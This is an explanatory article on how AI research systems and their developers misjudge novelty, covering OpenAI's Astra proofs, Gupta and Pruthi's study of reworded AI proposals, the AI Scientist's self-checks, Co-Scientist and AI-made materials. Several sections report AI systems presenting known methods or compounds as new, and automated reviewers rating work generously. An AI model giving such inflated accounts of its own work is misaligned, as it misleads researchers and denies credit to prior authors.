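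The two theorems don't fit together directly, because the first produces many expanders and the second requires one. Astra found a way to match the separate expanders and extract a single one that meets the requirement. For the second group, it used a copy of Thompson's group V, an infinite group whose multiplication table finite groups can't reproduce in this way. If the whole construction were sofic, the Kun–Thom theorem would imply that finite groups can reproduce V's table in this way, so the construction isn't sofic.

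Scientific American reported that Thom, whose theorem supplied half of the machinery, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". He and Kun soon extended it. MathWorld lists their August 2026 paper on further non-sofic groups, and another from the same month by Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge. The specialists evidently accepted that the theorem was new.

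The evidence of proper citation is stronger here than in the sphere-packing case. Scientific American said both results used recent ideas without proper citation. But the Rényi Institute, which had an obvious interest in Kun's share of the credit, noted that the manuscript identifies both theorems as the two main inputs to this part of the proof. The model-written narrative also credits Kun and Thom by name and explains the gap between their theorems. Fournier-Facio himself told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly, and he blamed "the big PR machine" instead.

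### "No progress" for a decade

Fournier-Facio criticised OpenAI's announcement for implying that people had reached a stalemate, when the papers by Kun and Thom showed they had not. OpenAI could narrowly defend the words "on the main result", because nobody had produced a non-sofic group before and Kun and Thom did not claim to. But most readers would conclude that there had been no recent progress on the problem, even though one of the two theorems that made the solution possible was only seven years old.

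OpenAI later changed the sentence to make it more accurate, according to Scientific American. A spokesperson told the magazine that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". Neither Miller nor Fournier-Facio had disputed that the results were correct. The company also planned small updates to the paper.

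The original sentence fits sphere packing better, because the exponent in the general upper bound had not changed since 1978. The announcement was defensible there, though the manuscript lacked a citation. For non-sofic groups, the announcement was misleading even though the manuscript had the citations. Readers therefore can't infer from the announcement what Astra, or the people who prepared the manuscript, believed about the prior work.

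A third result from the same batch shows how hard it can be for even a specialist to tell which parts of such a proof are new. It concerns games for two players who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. If they can't win one round with certainty, their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a bound on that chance that falls polynomially with the number of rounds, and Astra proved one that falls exponentially. In a reaction included in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen was gratified that the proof started where his own had left off. He suspected that specialists in neighbouring fields already knew some of its other techniques.

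In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen also complained that the write-up spends a long time on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. A colleague had sent him the write-up a couple of days before the announcement, but he had been too busy to read it. If OpenAI was counting on experts to notice missing sources, a couple of days was very little time.

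### Did Astra use unpublished ideas?

A more serious suspicion is that some of the ideas came from unpublished work. Liu notes that researchers in the field raised this possibility about the August results. The best-documented example is Thom's.

Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on matching expanders and extensions of the Kun–Thom results, the gap that Astra's proof fills. After the announcement, Thom emailed Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck at OpenAI to ask whether those conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process", according to his posts as quoted in The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*. Sellke replied in a single line that this had not happened.

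Thom later called the answer dishonest. He argued that it could only address whether Astra had looked up his conversations while working on the proof, and didn't explain how OpenAI had ruled out training on them. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he didn't switch off the setting that allows OpenAI to train on his chats until 29 June, and doing so doesn't settle whether OpenAI trained on earlier conversations. He also found Astra's approach surprising, because most researchers had favoured a different one, based on quantum games. He has not claimed to have proof, but has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

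The public evidence is circumstantial. Thom's conversations and the proof overlap in subject and timing, but both start from papers that had been available for years. Anyone who compared the two theorems would see that one yields many expanders and the other needs one. The less popular route may also have better suited a model that can try many combinations of published results. The denial is one line long, and outsiders can't check it because only OpenAI has the training records.

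Other models could in principle provide a test. An Anthropic model wouldn't normally have access to anybody's ChatGPT sessions, so if it found the same matching argument by itself, we would no longer need Thom's conversations to explain the proof. One commentator quoted by thezvi reported that Anthropic's model Fable had also proved the existence of non-sofic groups, but by then OpenAI's proof was public. In a more careful experiment, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave Fable the ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Neither sphere packing nor non-sofic groups was among the five, so the experiment doesn't settle Thom's question. Alpöge had noticed the two models using essentially the same argument in only one of the five cases.

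If Astra did draw on the conversations, the theorem would still be new, but the omission would be worse than a missing reference to a published paper. No literature search could have revealed the source, and Thom and his colleague would have lost the chance to publish first.

### Claude's elliptic curves

The complaint about Anthropic's Claude models in October was simpler. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number. Curves of high rank are hard to find. Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, the record until he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024.

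The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo objected that somebody else had to "reverse engineer" Claude's examples to show that they exploited work by Elkies, alone and with Klagsbrun (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, an account on the social network Mathstodon).

It is relatively easy to check whether a curve breaks the record for rank, because the earlier records are public and anyone with the right software can verify the solutions that establish a minimum rank. Lozano-Robledo complained that an account of the method was missing, not that anyone had misjudged the record. Without that account, readers could easily credit Claude with finding a new way to search. The quotation is the only direct evidence here for the omission, and it doesn't show whether Claude failed to name its sources or the people who announced the curves left them out.

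### Navier–Stokes with a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official formulation accepts several kinds of answer, including a proof that singularities never form without an outside force or a proof that they can form under a smooth one.

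On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can happen with a smooth force. Liu points out that mathematicians expected the version with a force to be much easier than the one without and consider it less interesting. That is an objection to the result's importance and doesn't affect its novelty.

Quanta Magazine reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge announced closely related work twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had constructed singularities, also with a smooth force, for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress the previous week and then adopted their method for the full problem.

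The two sides agree on part of the chronology. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It assigned agents to every version of the Navier–Stokes problem and to other famous problems. Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem without a force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

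Such a rumour is useful even if it contains no mathematics, because it suggests that a problem is ready to be solved. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI received anything more. Bubeck emphatically denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof and said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method. But Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

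The similarity may have a published source. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Buckmaster attributes much of his success to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already taken steps towards such singularities. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the two mathematicians' papers. The main text of OpenAI's announcement names neither of them. This omission is the clearest failure to acknowledge prior work in this case, regardless of what happened to anyone's private data.

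Buckmaster had also put drafts of the project into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while he and Alpöge were working on it. OpenAI at first said that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom focused on this admission because OpenAI had answered his own question without any such qualification. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a later update in which OpenAI ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months, including through training. Awan concludes that there is no basis for saying that OpenAI copied the unpublished work. However, OpenAI's assurance covers only one of the two collaborators and only those two months.

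In the one clear misjudgment of novelty in this dispute, OpenAI briefly thought that its new theorem was already known, the opposite of the errors on Bloom's list. When it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge on 6 September, it believed from the rumour that they had already solved Navier–Stokes, and by its own account it offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. Only then did it learn that their result was about the Euler equations.

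## Does the same happen in machine learning, biology and materials science?

A theorem has an exact statement, so once someone finds the earlier paper, it is usually quick to settle whether the result is new. But machine learning proposals describe methods in ordinary prose, and one method can have several names. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tried to find out how many AI-written proposals reword existing methods. They asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents.

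### Experts who went looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, using code from an earlier study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. The experts all worked on language technology and chose topics they knew well. Each set of five proposals went to an expert on its topic, who picked three to examine. Developers had already published the other 14 as showcase examples. Four came from Si's study, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results.

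The experts scored each document for its similarity to earlier work.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Score settled by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step for step | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method is a mixture of two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
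| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They emailed the supposed source's authors whenever an expert gave one of these scores, and adjusted the score based on the reply. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors in six more cases, and including those brings the share to 36%.

The last column also shows how often the experts overreached. Emails were sent only about documents with a first score of 4 or 5. In six of the 18 cases where authors replied, or a third, the supposed victims rejected the accusation and the document ended up with a 3 or a 2. If a third of the unanswered cases would have gone the same way, the total comes to 16 documents, or 32%.

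The showcase documents did worse than the new proposals. Authors confirmed five cases among the 14 showcases and seven among the 36 new proposals, though with numbers this small the difference may be chance. Developers presumably chose their showcases with some care, yet some still contained old methods.

One of the four examples from Si's study, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to tell when a language model is unsure of its answer. The method is to ask the model the same question several times, measure how similar the answers are in meaning, and treat them as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. If the answers are poorly connected, the model is probably unsure. Zhen Lin and two colleagues had published this method in 2023 in *Generating with Confidence*. The proposal calls their "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of link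 strengths, a "resonance graph". Gupta and Pruthi could match each part of the proposed method to a section of the paper, and Lin and the two colleagues agreed with the score of 5.

### Why the earlier reviewers had missed it

Experts had already reviewed this proposal for Si's study, and they didn't spot the match. That study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write and review ideas, without telling reviewers which ideas came from an AI. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones, at about 5.6 versus 4.8 on a ten-point scale. According to *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research tools, language models' judgments of novelty matched the experts' less closely than other people's did.

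The two findings can both be true. Readers rate an idea's novelty by how unfamiliar it looks, mostly compared with what they remember, so new vocabulary can raise the rating of a known method. Someone looking for a source translates the proposal back into ordinary terms before searching, and needs only one matching paper to show that the method is known. Si and colleagues also compared average ratings, and one set of proposals can have a higher average than another even if a quarter of the proposals in it are old methods.

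Asking experts to look for plagiarism also introduces bias. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts that they expected to find significant plagiarism, and asked them to concentrate on strong cases "to support this thesis". Replies from the researchers who wrote the suspected sources corrected some of this, although people who hear that a machine has copied their paper aren't neutral judges either. However, the experts probably missed some sources, because they had limited time and considered only papers published by April 2024, when the model's training data ended.

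A bigger gap is that nobody searched in the same way for the sources of proposals written by people, so we can't tell how much worse the AI systems were than people. Human researchers also present known ideas as their own contributions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, collected 160 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference for 2022 and 2023 in which a reviewer had attributed one of the contributions to an earlier paper. The conference accepted 62 of them anyway.

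"Plagiarism" is also a stronger word than the evidence supports. A matching earlier method shows that the proposal isn't new, but not that the model took the method from that paper.

### Detectors that caught little

The fresh proposals had all passed an automated check before the experts saw them. In this check, a language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a large database of papers, and compares the proposal with the ten most relevant results. The check discards only about 1% of proposals.

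To test such tools on more material, Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o was given a disguised paper alongside its source, it recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, Claude caught 51% of the copies and GPT-4o caught 69%, so most failures came from not finding the source, rather than from misjudging it.

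Turnitin, a commercial service that many universities use, caught none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi submitted to it. Turnitin looks for matching text, and the disguise had changed the text. OpenScholar, a search system that covers 45 million papers, also caught none. On the real documents with confirmed sources, OpenScholar suggested the right paper once and Turnitin never did.

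Some of the copies were poorly disguised. In one that the Semantic Scholar check caught, GPT-4o had renamed every component of the method but kept the original's figures, including an 85% reduction in computing and one day of training on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The experiment also measured only missed copies. Because every item was a copy, a tool that called everything a copy would have scored 100%.

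### An outside test of the AI Scientist

The AI Scientist runs a similar check before any experiment. It searches Semantic Scholar in up to ten rounds, reads up to ten results per query, and labels the idea as novel if it finds no clear match. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) installed the system and gave it a topic they knew, reducing the energy use of recommender systems. The system generated ten ideas, and they supplied two more as seeds, knowing that neither was really new.

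It labelled all 12 as novel. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a model, which adjusts the model after each small batch of examples. Micro-batching, which divides the batch into smaller pieces, is a well-known technique. Adaptive learning rates, one of the two seeds, are also well known. They change the size of the adjustments as training goes on.

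Beel and colleagues suspect that the system matches keywords instead of understanding the literature. This could explain why it would miss an old idea with a new name, but it doesn't explain the error on the other seed well. That seed was e-fold cross-validation, a recent way of testing a model with fewer repetitions. Papers on Semantic Scholar used that name, but the AI Scientist labelled the idea as novel and wrote a manuscript that didn't cite them. A simple search for the name would have found them, so the fault more likely lay in the queries the system wrote or in how it judged the results.

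A similar failure occurred in one of the showcase papers that Gupta and Pruthi examined. The AI Scientist's "DualDiff" paper combines two models that generate data, using a gating mechanism to set the weight of each. An earlier paper, *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, had an identical gating mechanism, and its authors confirmed a score of 5. The AI Scientist didn't cite that paper, although its procedure allows 20 rounds of searching for papers to cite.

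Beel's test was small, covering one topic and one dataset, and it used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. In earlier trials the system had occasionally rejected an idea, so it didn't label every idea "novel". Some of the ten ideas may also have been new to recommender systems, although the techniques were old. Liu and colleagues have since included the AI Scientist's check in a larger comparison, where the checks that rejected more copies also tended to reject more new ideas.

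### AgentRxiv's look at its own discoveries

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) examined the novelty of their own system's output in *AgentRxiv*. AgentRxiv is an archive where research agents upload papers and read each other's. In the main experiment, agents wrote 40 papers in succession on improving a small model's score on 500 mathematics problems by changing how it is prompted. The best method, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, raised the score from 70.2% to 78.2%.

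Three plagiarism detectors found nothing in the abstracts of the best papers, but given Gupta and Pruthi's results, this is weak evidence of originality. Schmidgall and Moor learned more by reading the papers, and concluded that the better discoveries had some new elements but "were primarily perturbations of existing algorithms". For example, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging has a model reason along several paths and combines the results according to how confident it is in each. This closely resembles self-consistency, a well-known technique in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen.

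They still call the method "a potentially novel contribution", which seems fair for a variant whose details may be new. But the agents gave their methods names like "Meta-Mirror Prompting" and "Dual-Role Divergence Prompting", so anyone who sees only a title would miss the similarity to related methods.

### Newer models

Later evidence is more encouraging, though it measures something different, which is whether a model's ideas match later papers. Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model with training data up to January 2026, write 3,000 proposals based on 30 recent papers. They then checked the proposals against work that appeared after March 2026. For 407 proposals (about 14%), at least one contribution appeared in the later papers and none appeared in the earlier ones. The model can't have read the later papers, so it could evidently produce ideas that researchers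 were about to publish.

However, another language model labelled the proposals, comparing each with only the eight most similar earlier papers from a limited collection, so some of the 407 may have older sources elsewhere. The other 86% weren't necessarily old, since many may be ideas that nobody has taken up. The figure therefore can't show whether the share of recycled proposals has fallen since Gupta and Pruthi's study.

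Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives a reason to expect the problem to persist. Agents tuned for caution tend to drift towards what is already known, and agents tuned for originality make more mistakes. According to the essay, researchers still need better ways to evaluate novelty. It opens with an AI system that reached an unpublished biological result, and the prior work on that result deserves a closer look.

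### The phage tails

The system is Google's Co-Scientist, in which groups of language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The result came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London, who study how DNA moves between bacteria.

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA spread by exploiting phages, and one family of them, called cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids but no tails. The Imperial team had found cf-PICIs in many host species and wanted to know how they got there, because a phage's tail usually lets it enter only a narrow range of bacteria.

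Their experiments showed that the capsids can pick up tails from different phage species, which lets the DNA enter new species of bacteria, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. Before publishing, the team tested Co-Scientist by asking it the question. They had thought about the topic for more than ten years and had recent unpublished experiments on it, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses, and the first was the team's own. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and it didn't.

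A good part of this was already public in the title of a paper the team published in January 2023, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023). According to its summary, cf-PICIs package their DNA in their own small capsids and take only the tails from phages. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the team had given this paper to Co-Scientist. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces had all been in print, though in different places, and that the system had put them together.

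The missing step concerned where the tails come from. According to thinkmicrobe's *ay ay ay ai*, the team knew in 2023 that a "helper" phage, which sets off the production of new particles, also supplies their tails. The later experimental paper, *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He and colleagues, 2025), started from the hypothesis that the capsids might also join the tails of phages that aren't their helpers. Someone who knows that these elements need only a tail, and that the tail determines the host, would need little further reasoning to reach that idea.

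This argument is easy to overdo in hindsight, because other explanations were possible and Co-Scientist listed four. The team also spent years establishing that the mechanism is real, which a hypothesis alone can't do. But Co-Scientist's contribution was one inference from published facts, including the key fact that these elements take tails from phages.

Some accounts describe the wrong part as unknown. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) presents the mystery as how viruses without tails inject their DNA, explains that they use other viruses' tails, and concludes that Co-Scientist "could have known nothing of it". That explanation was in the title of the 2023 paper. *Conjecture Machines* describes the result as unpublished and known only inside Penadés's lab, which is accurate for the cross-species step but omits how much of the background was public.

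Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), who ran the test, present the mechanism as their own finding. They write in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that Co-Scientist's top hypothesis "matched our experimentally confirmed mechanism". The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page, *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, also makes clear that the scientists discovered it first. A later survey, *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing*, reverses the order. It says that Co-Scientist generated the hypothesis, that experiments then validated it, and that the mechanism reveals "a previously unknown route" for genes to move between bacteria. A reader of that passage would credit Co-Scientist with a discovery that the Imperial team had already made.

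### Co-Scientist's liver drugs

Nature published the main paper on the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia, it appeared with a paper on Robin, another system of cooperating agents, and both teams emphasised that a scientist would always be involved.

Google DeepMind's own announcement (2026) features a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis. One of them, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring.

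According to the announcement, one of the drugs "had only been linked to liver fibrosis in a handful of papers". This was meant as praise for finding something obscure, but it also means that the link was already in print. The year before, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics had said in New Scientist that all the drugs were well established as antifibrotic and that there was nothing new in the finding. The experiments could still be valuable, because they compared the drugs directly in human cells. That is a new test of a known idea, which is easy to confuse with a new idea in a press release.

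### New compounds that may have been old ones

It ought to be easier to tell whether an inorganic material is already known, because databases record the formula and crystal structure of hundreds of thousands of crystals.

In November 2023, Gerbrand Ceder's team in Berkeley reported in Nature that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. The team had chosen the 58 using calculations of which compounds were likely to be stable. The lab used models trained on published recipes to plan how to make them, robots to mix and heat the powders, and software to identify the products from their X-ray scattering patterns, which depend on how the atoms are arranged.

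Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues examined the products one at a time and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the X-ray patterns fitted the claimed compounds poorly, so the software had probably misidentified the powder. In many other cases, the calculations gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. Chemists already knew many of the compounds in this disordered form. The ordered version looked new because no database contained it, but the robot had most likely made the known disordered one.

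Ceder acknowledged that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had. He defended the paper as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new.

A second project had the same problem a little over a year later. MatterGen, a Microsoft model, generates crystal structures with properties requested by the user. Its developers published it in Nature in January 2025 and included one compound that collaborators had made, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. Mikkel Juelsholt argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025) that this was the same as a disordered compound that chemists had reported in 1972, and that the old compound was in MatterGen's training data. The earlier formula, Ta½Cr½O₂, has one chromium atom for each tantalum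 atom instead of two, so anyone searching for the new formula would have missed it.

MatterGen's developers reported that tantalum and chromium were mixed in their sample, and they introduced a method for recognising when two ordered structures are versions of the same disordered crystal. According to Juelsholt, they still presented a known compound as new.

### What would count as the same thing?

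Chemists have the best tools for checking whether a result is already known. For small molecules, standard codes turn every drawing of the same molecule into the same string of characters, so looking up the string is usually enough. Crystals need more care because the formula can mislead, as it did for the tantalum chromium oxide, and the structure is a reliable guide only if someone has measured it properly and allowed for disorder.

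Mathematicians can't look results up this way, but once they have two statements they can try to prove that one implies the other. Biologists usually can't do even that, because their hypotheses vary in how detailed they are. For example, it was known in 2023 that these elements steal phage tails, but not that they steal tails from other phage species. A one-line summary of the newer claim can leave out "from other phage species", which reduces it to the claim that was already known.

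Machine learning is the hardest of these fields to check. There is no formula for deciding whether a "resonance graph" is the same as a weighted adjacency matrix, so Gupta and Pruthi had to ask the people who wrote the original paper. Running the two methods wouldn't show whether they are the same either, because different methods can get the same score on a test, and a small change in settings can change a method's score.

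## When do AI systems dismiss or overlook something new?

Most of the mistakes described so far were discovered when someone found an earlier paper. The opposite mistake, wrongly deciding that an idea is old, is harder to catch. A research agent that makes this mistake drops the idea without running an experiment or writing a paper, so nobody has much reason to complain. Showing that the agent was wrong would also require establishing that no earlier source exists, which is much harder than finding one.

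The false dismissals we know about were made by people, not models, and were caught because somebody checked. OpenAI believed its Navier–Stokes theorem was already known until it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge. Six of the plagiarism accusations in Gupta and Pruthi's study were found to be wrong only when they emailed the supposed victims.

An overlooked result leaves more to go on, provided that its producer published the work containing it.

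### A circuit bound inside a paper about matrices

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released seven manuscripts. One of them, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, settled a question that goes back to the late 1960s. As we saw earlier, multiplying two N×N matrices takes roughly N^ω operations, where ω is the exponent in the title. In *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, Zhou (2026) reports that the best upper bound on ω was still about 2.371 in August, and that OpenAI lowered it to 2.258 in September and to 9/4 in October. The November paper proves that no method can do better.

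The proof uses a theorem about element distinctness, the task of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. That theorem also implies a result about Boolean circuits that many computer scientists would consider major.

A Boolean circuit is a set of gates, each of which combines at most two bits into one, and its size is the number of gates. Simple counting shows that most functions of N bits need circuits whose size grows exponentially with N. Yet for half a century nobody could prove that any specific function that computers calculate efficiently needs circuits that grow faster than a fixed multiple of N. According to Zhou, the best lower bounds proved for such functions were about 3.1N in 2022 and about 4N in 2026. The day before OpenAI's release, Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, proved a bound of roughly 2.4n for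 a standard problem about logical formulas.

OpenAI's theorem concerns lists of 2^w words with 2w bits each, so the whole list has N = 2w × 2^w bits. For w = 10, that is 1,024 words of 20 bits, or 20,480 bits, and a circuit that compares every pair of words needs about 21 million gates. For very long lists, sorting the words first and comparing neighbours takes far fewer gates, a number proportional to N log N. By the new lower bound, every circuit needs at least a constant times N × w^η gates, for some fixed positive η. Since w^η grows without limit, no fixed multiple of N is enough for every list. The growth may be extremely slow, because the proof doesn't give a value for η. If η were 0.01, w^η would reach 2 only when w was 2^100.

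OpenAI proved the theorem for tensor networks rather than for circuits. A tensor network consists of small tables of numbers joined by wires, each carrying a bit. To evaluate it, we try every combination of bits on the internal wires, multiply the table entries that each combination selects, and add up the products. We can turn any circuit into such a network by replacing each gate with a table that has a 1 wherever the output bit is right for the inputs and a 0 elsewhere. Further tables copy any bit that several gates use, and a last one has a 1 for the answer "yes" and a 0 for "no". For a given input, only the combination that matches the circuit's actual calculation can have a nonzero product, so the sum is 1 if the circuit answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no".

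A circuit can be translated into a network that is only a constant factor larger than the circuit and its input. So if networks for element distinctness have to grow faster than linearly, circuits do too. OpenAI's paper contained both the theorem about networks and this translation, but not the conclusion about circuits that follows from them.

Daniel Weis drew that conclusion in a manuscript dated 25 November, as Zhou notes. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University pointed out the same consequence in New Scientist on 4 December, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). We can't tell who saw it first, since Williams and Zamir may have noticed it well before the article appeared. OpenAI's Lean proof had covered only the networks, so Go Check Yourself, a site that audits computer-checked proofs, wrote a Lean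 proof of the missing step. The new proof gives a minimum of (N × w^η − 3N)/4 gates for all large enough w.

The new bound is apparently the first superlinear one for an easily computed function on unrestricted Boolean circuits. An October paper by OpenAI, which disproved a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve, already contained a superlinear bound of about N√(log N). But that bound held only for infinitely many input lengths, not all large ones, and for a function from a far larger class that includes extremely hard problems. Researchers had also proved superlinear bounds for element distinctness on more restricted kinds of circuit. The new bound is still far from settling whether P equals NP, which would take a bound that outgrows every power of N.

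OpenAI probably left out the corollary about circuits because the argument about matrices needs the stronger statement about networks and doesn't require the corollary. It is less likely that OpenAI was unfamiliar with such results, because the October paper presents its circuit bound as a numbered corollary, although we don't know whether a model or a person put it there.

This result was overlooked in the sense that OpenAI didn't report it as new. The omission doesn't show that the model judged the bound to be known, or that it considered the question at all. Without the model's reasoning, we can't tell whether it never noticed the consequence or noticed it and left it out. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the New Scientist article, says that nobody at OpenAI noticed. Its evidence is that the paper doesn't flag the bound and that the company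 didn't reply to New Scientist, which isn't enough to show what OpenAI's staff knew.

Specialists were also focused on other results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the release the next day (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). He was astonished that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2 for ω, and he discussed another of the seven papers, but he didn't mention circuits. He had had the papers only since the previous evening, and he thinks it may take years to understand proofs like these. According to Faisal, Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". Even so, someone recovered the missing result within a day, because OpenAI had published the whole argument. Zhou has since extended it to certain versions of the satisfiability problem.

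### How AI reviewers judge novelty

Dismissals also appear in reviews of papers. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews with those of five automated reviewing systems on 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. A language model extracted each review's statements about novelty and labelled them. One system, SEA, called the contribution novel in 83% of these statements, compared with 62% for the human reviews. Another, DeepReview, called it novel in 41%, not novel in 21%, and left the matter unclear in 35%.

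DeepReview is the only one of the five that searches the literature. The others rely on the submitted paper and whatever they learned in training. DeepReview's scepticism may therefore come from finding related work, but the systems also differ in design and training, so one example can't show that the search is the cause.

Phan and colleagues measured how well earlier papers supported each statement. Their software searches Semantic Scholar, and a language model then rates the support from −2 to +2. The researchers had no independent record of which contributions were new, so the percentages don't measure accuracy. SEA may have been too generous, DeepReview too harsh, or both.

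In this test, a reviewer's claim that a method is new gains support whenever the search finds no close match, but a claim that it is old gets full support only when the search finds the specific paper that came first. Claims of novelty had better support for every reviewer, human or automated, which Phan and colleagues attribute to the test rather than to any weakness of the language models.

Of the reviewers that Phan and colleagues compare by stance, SEA was the most generous and also had the highest overall score for support, 0.854 out of 1. Human reviews scored 0.802 and DeepReview came last with 0.769. Phan and colleagues recognise that SEA tends to agree with a paper's authors, yet they recommend it for checking novelty claims against the literature. That advice is hard to accept, because a reviewer that called everything new would probably do well on the same measure.

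Their audit of the method found that only 42% of the extracted "novelty claims" were valid. Most of the rest weren't judgments of novelty, so the figures of 83%, 62% and 41% are rough. The search recovered just 34% of the works reviewers had cited, so a correct verdict of "not novel" would often have looked unsupported. Its date filter also works by calendar year, so a paper from December can count as prior work for one submitted in January.

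### Comparing ideas with later papers

If a model rates an idea as unoriginal and researchers later publish the same idea to acclaim, the rating looks like a mistake. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) looked for this pattern in past data. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote 200 research ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of the ideas, it could consult papers published before June 2023. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B then rated all the ideas from 1 to 10.

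Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea scored highly if it closely resembled a paper that had many citations or appeared at a leading conference, and it scored zero if it resembled none of the papers. Of the ideas written with access to papers, 81% had at least one match, compared with 42% of those written without access. Qwen3 nevertheless rated the ideas written without access as more novel, at 7.11 on average versus 6.68.

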